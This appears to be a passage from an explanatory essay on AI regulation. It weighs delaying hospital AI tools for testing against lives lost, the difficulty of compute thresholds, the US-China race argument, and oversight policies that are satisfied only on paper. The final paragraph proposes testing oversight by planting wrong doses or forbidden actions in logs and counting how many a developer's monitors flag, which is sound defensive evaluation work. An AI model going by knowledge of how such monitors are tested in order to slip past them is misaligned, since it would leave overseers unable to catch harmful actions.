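
Delaying AI tools to test them can also cause deaths. Suppose ten hospital AI tools are ready and testing them would take a year. Nine would each save 100 lives in that year. The tenth has a fault that would kill 300 people before anyone noticed. Testing all ten first would prevent those 300 deaths but fail to prevent 900 others. If the fault would kill 1,000 people before anyone noticed, testing first would save more lives.

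Faults can stay hidden for a long time, as they did in Epic's sepsis tool, so a regulator could require a trial before a tool is used more widely. Some patients would still have access to the tool during the trial, as in Kenya, where about half of the clinical officers had the AI assistant. The regulator could then keep watching for harms too rare for the trial to detect.

Pausing the most powerful models is a blunter measure, because it delays their good uses along with the bad ones. Thresholds are also hard to set. Officials can check a count of training calculations fairly easily, but developers keep getting more ability out of the same amount of computing. A model trained with fewer than 10^26 calculations in 2028 may be more dangerous than one trained with more than that in 2026.

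Both agendas face the objection that the United States is competing with China. President Trump says the country must not lose its lead, according to PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026). Marcus replies that the two countries should make a deal. Carchidi answers that nobody would accept air travel if one flight in five crashed, so a country gains most from AI that it can trust in critical work. His argument is stronger for hospitals than for weapons, because a government that fears a rival will act first may accept more errors in its weapons.

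An organisation can also satisfy many safety rules on paper. A hospital could write in its safety file that a nurse approves every dose, then give the nurse only 15 seconds to check each one. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight expected of them. He warned that these policies can make a faulty system look acceptable. Developers can also comply on paper with SB 53, which lets them write the safety plan they must follow.

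Regulators could ask for evidence that oversight works. Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that researchers want tests of the AI and its users together, including tests in which the AI performs badly. A hospital might have to show that nurses with their normal workload caught at least 18 of 20 wrong doses that testers had planted. For a powerful model, an outside team could plant forbidden actions in the logs and count how many the developer's monitors flagged.
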